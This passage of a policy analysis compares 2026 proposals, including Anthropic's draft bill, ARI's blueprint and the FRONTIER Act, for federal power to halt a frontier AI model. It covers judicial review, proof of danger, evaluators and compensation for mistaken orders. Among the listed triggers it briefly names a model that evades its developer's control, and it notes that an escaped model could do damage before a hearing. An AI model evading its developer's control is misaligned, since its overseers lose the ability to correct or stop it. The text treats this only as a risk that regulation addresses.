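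The government stopped a model within hours and obtained commitments on conduct within three weeks, which no other regulator in this field has managed. It did so without proving anything, and the Cato Institute (2026) objected that the scarcity of known facts was itself worrying for the rule of law. Even a wealthy developer with the best lawyers needs time to contest an order, and it loses money every day its main product is offline, so it may have to accept terms that a court would never have imposed.

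### Two proposals for blocking a model

Two 2026 proposals would replace that improvised power with a statute. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. ARI's blueprint describes a federal regulator for companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training and build models using at least 10²⁶ operations. The table also covers the FRONTIER Act, the bill to which critics compared Anthropic's draft.

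| | Anthropic's draft | ARI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Senior officials named in the statute | The Secretary of Commerce |
| How long before the government must face a judge | It needs the judge's order first | 72 hours | Up to 45 days, except for constitutional claims |
| Danger the government must show | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Present or imminent "severe harm", with no figure | The same figures as Anthropic's draft, from a longer list of causes |
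| How the court decides | On its own view of the evidence | Substantial evidence | Whether the order was arbitrary and capricious |

Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove the most. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, says officials would also have to explain why nothing milder would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. This closely resembles the test that defeated the asbestos ban, but the agency would have days instead of ten years.

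The government's evidence would come largely from independent evaluators that register with the Commerce Department but need no license. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. If a developer chose a lax evaluator, the department might have no evidence to show the judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to be the least bothersome. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law.

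Under ARI's approach, an emergency order would take effect at once, before any court review, and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the judge decided, up to a fixed limit. Government examiners would have been testing the developer's models from the start, so officials would have their own evidence. Development or release would stop during any dispute about whether a safeguard works.

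US workplace-safety officials who find an imminent danger must ask a judge to act if the employer won't, while a federal mine inspector can order everyone out immediately and defend the order later. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, compared his company's draft to the rules for workplace and chemical emergencies. The mine rule seems the closer comparison, since an escaped model can do damage before a hearing starts.

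An order issued before a judge reviews it has to be short. Suppose, using invented figures, that a halt costs a developer $30 million a day and the danger, if real, would cause $1 billion in damage. Stopping the model for three days costs $90 million, which is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 9%. Stopping it for 45 days costs $1.35 billion, more than the damage itself. These figures leave out deaths, which would justify a longer halt. On these assumptions, 72 hours seems a reasonable time for officials to act on incomplete evidence, and the FRONTIER Act's 45 days seems too long without a judge's review.

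#### The developers' case

Developers have good reason to want a judge involved early. The administration that would hold these powers designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. Bullock, who wanted a stronger bill, conceded that weakening the emergency power might make sense if one didn't trust the president to use it responsibly. The government could also use its control over a release date to extract concessions unrelated to safety.

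The FRONTIER Act gives developers some protection. The Secretary of Commerce must normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, hand over the information behind the order, and notify Congress within three days. The Secretary must also show adequate evidence at a hearing, but the hearing officer can be someone the Secretary chose, which in effect lets the accuser hear the first appeal. ARI's early court review protects developers better, but its blueprint leaves "severe harm" undefined. A statute based on it would need to define the term so that developers could tell in advance what would trigger an order.

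None of the three proposals specifies who pays for a mistaken order. In private lawsuits, a party that obtains a temporary order usually has to post security to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong, but the federal rules exempt the US government. A public fund to compensate developers that a court later vindicates would make officials more careful and their power to issue orders easier to accept. Large payouts would worry a small regulator, so the money should come from the general treasury.

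A single federal process would protect developers from improvised orders like the one in June. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft, as Calvin reads it, would also stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that halt a model to prevent such a catastrophe. That could rule out part of what Florida has asked its court to do to OpenAI. The draft would leave only one regulator able to stop a model, and no one else could act if that regulator lacked the staff or the will.

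Anthropic said within days that it would revise the draft. Cimino, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed", and also defended a meaningful standard of proof in court. Criticism also came from the other side, with former White House AI adviser David Sacks saying that a lower threshold for covered models would hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

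On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that moves closer to ARI's position. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and evaluators inside each company with employee-like access. The outline would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones and let the government block a model, but it does not specify who would have to prove what. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities that take over in January to press for frontier safety rules, though a Republican president makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.
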